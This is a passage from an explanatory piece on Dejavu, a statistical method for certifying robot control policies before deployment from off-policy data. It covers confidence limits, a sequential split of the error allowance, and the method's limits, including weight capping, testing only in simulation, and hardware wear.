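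0.5 × 1.6 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 150 = 70,

compared with 100 for the old one.

Dejavu calculates an upper confidence limit on this cost and deploys the new policy only if the limit is within budget. The limit remains valid however often the engineers check it, so they can stop collecting data as soon as the policy passes. Dejavu also divides a total allowance for mistakes among all future tests. In its simplest form, a 5% allowance gives 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second and 0.42% to the third, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. A bad simulator can increase the amount of real data needed, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

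The two policies have to be similar because the ratios at each step multiply to give an episode's weight. Ten steps with a ratio of 1.6 give a weight of about 110, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. Dejavu caps the weights, but if any weight exceeds the cap, the estimated cost may be too low. The old policy must also vary its actions, since episodes in which it always brakes gently contain no information about braking hard. Tangri and Calliess tested the method with simulators in place of the real machine, so its performance on hardware is still unknown.

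The check also assumes that the robot stays the same. Engineers cannot use data from a robot with new motors to certify a policy for the same robot after a year of wear. They would have to collect new data after each significant change, and would first need to know that the old policy is still safe enough to run while collecting it.
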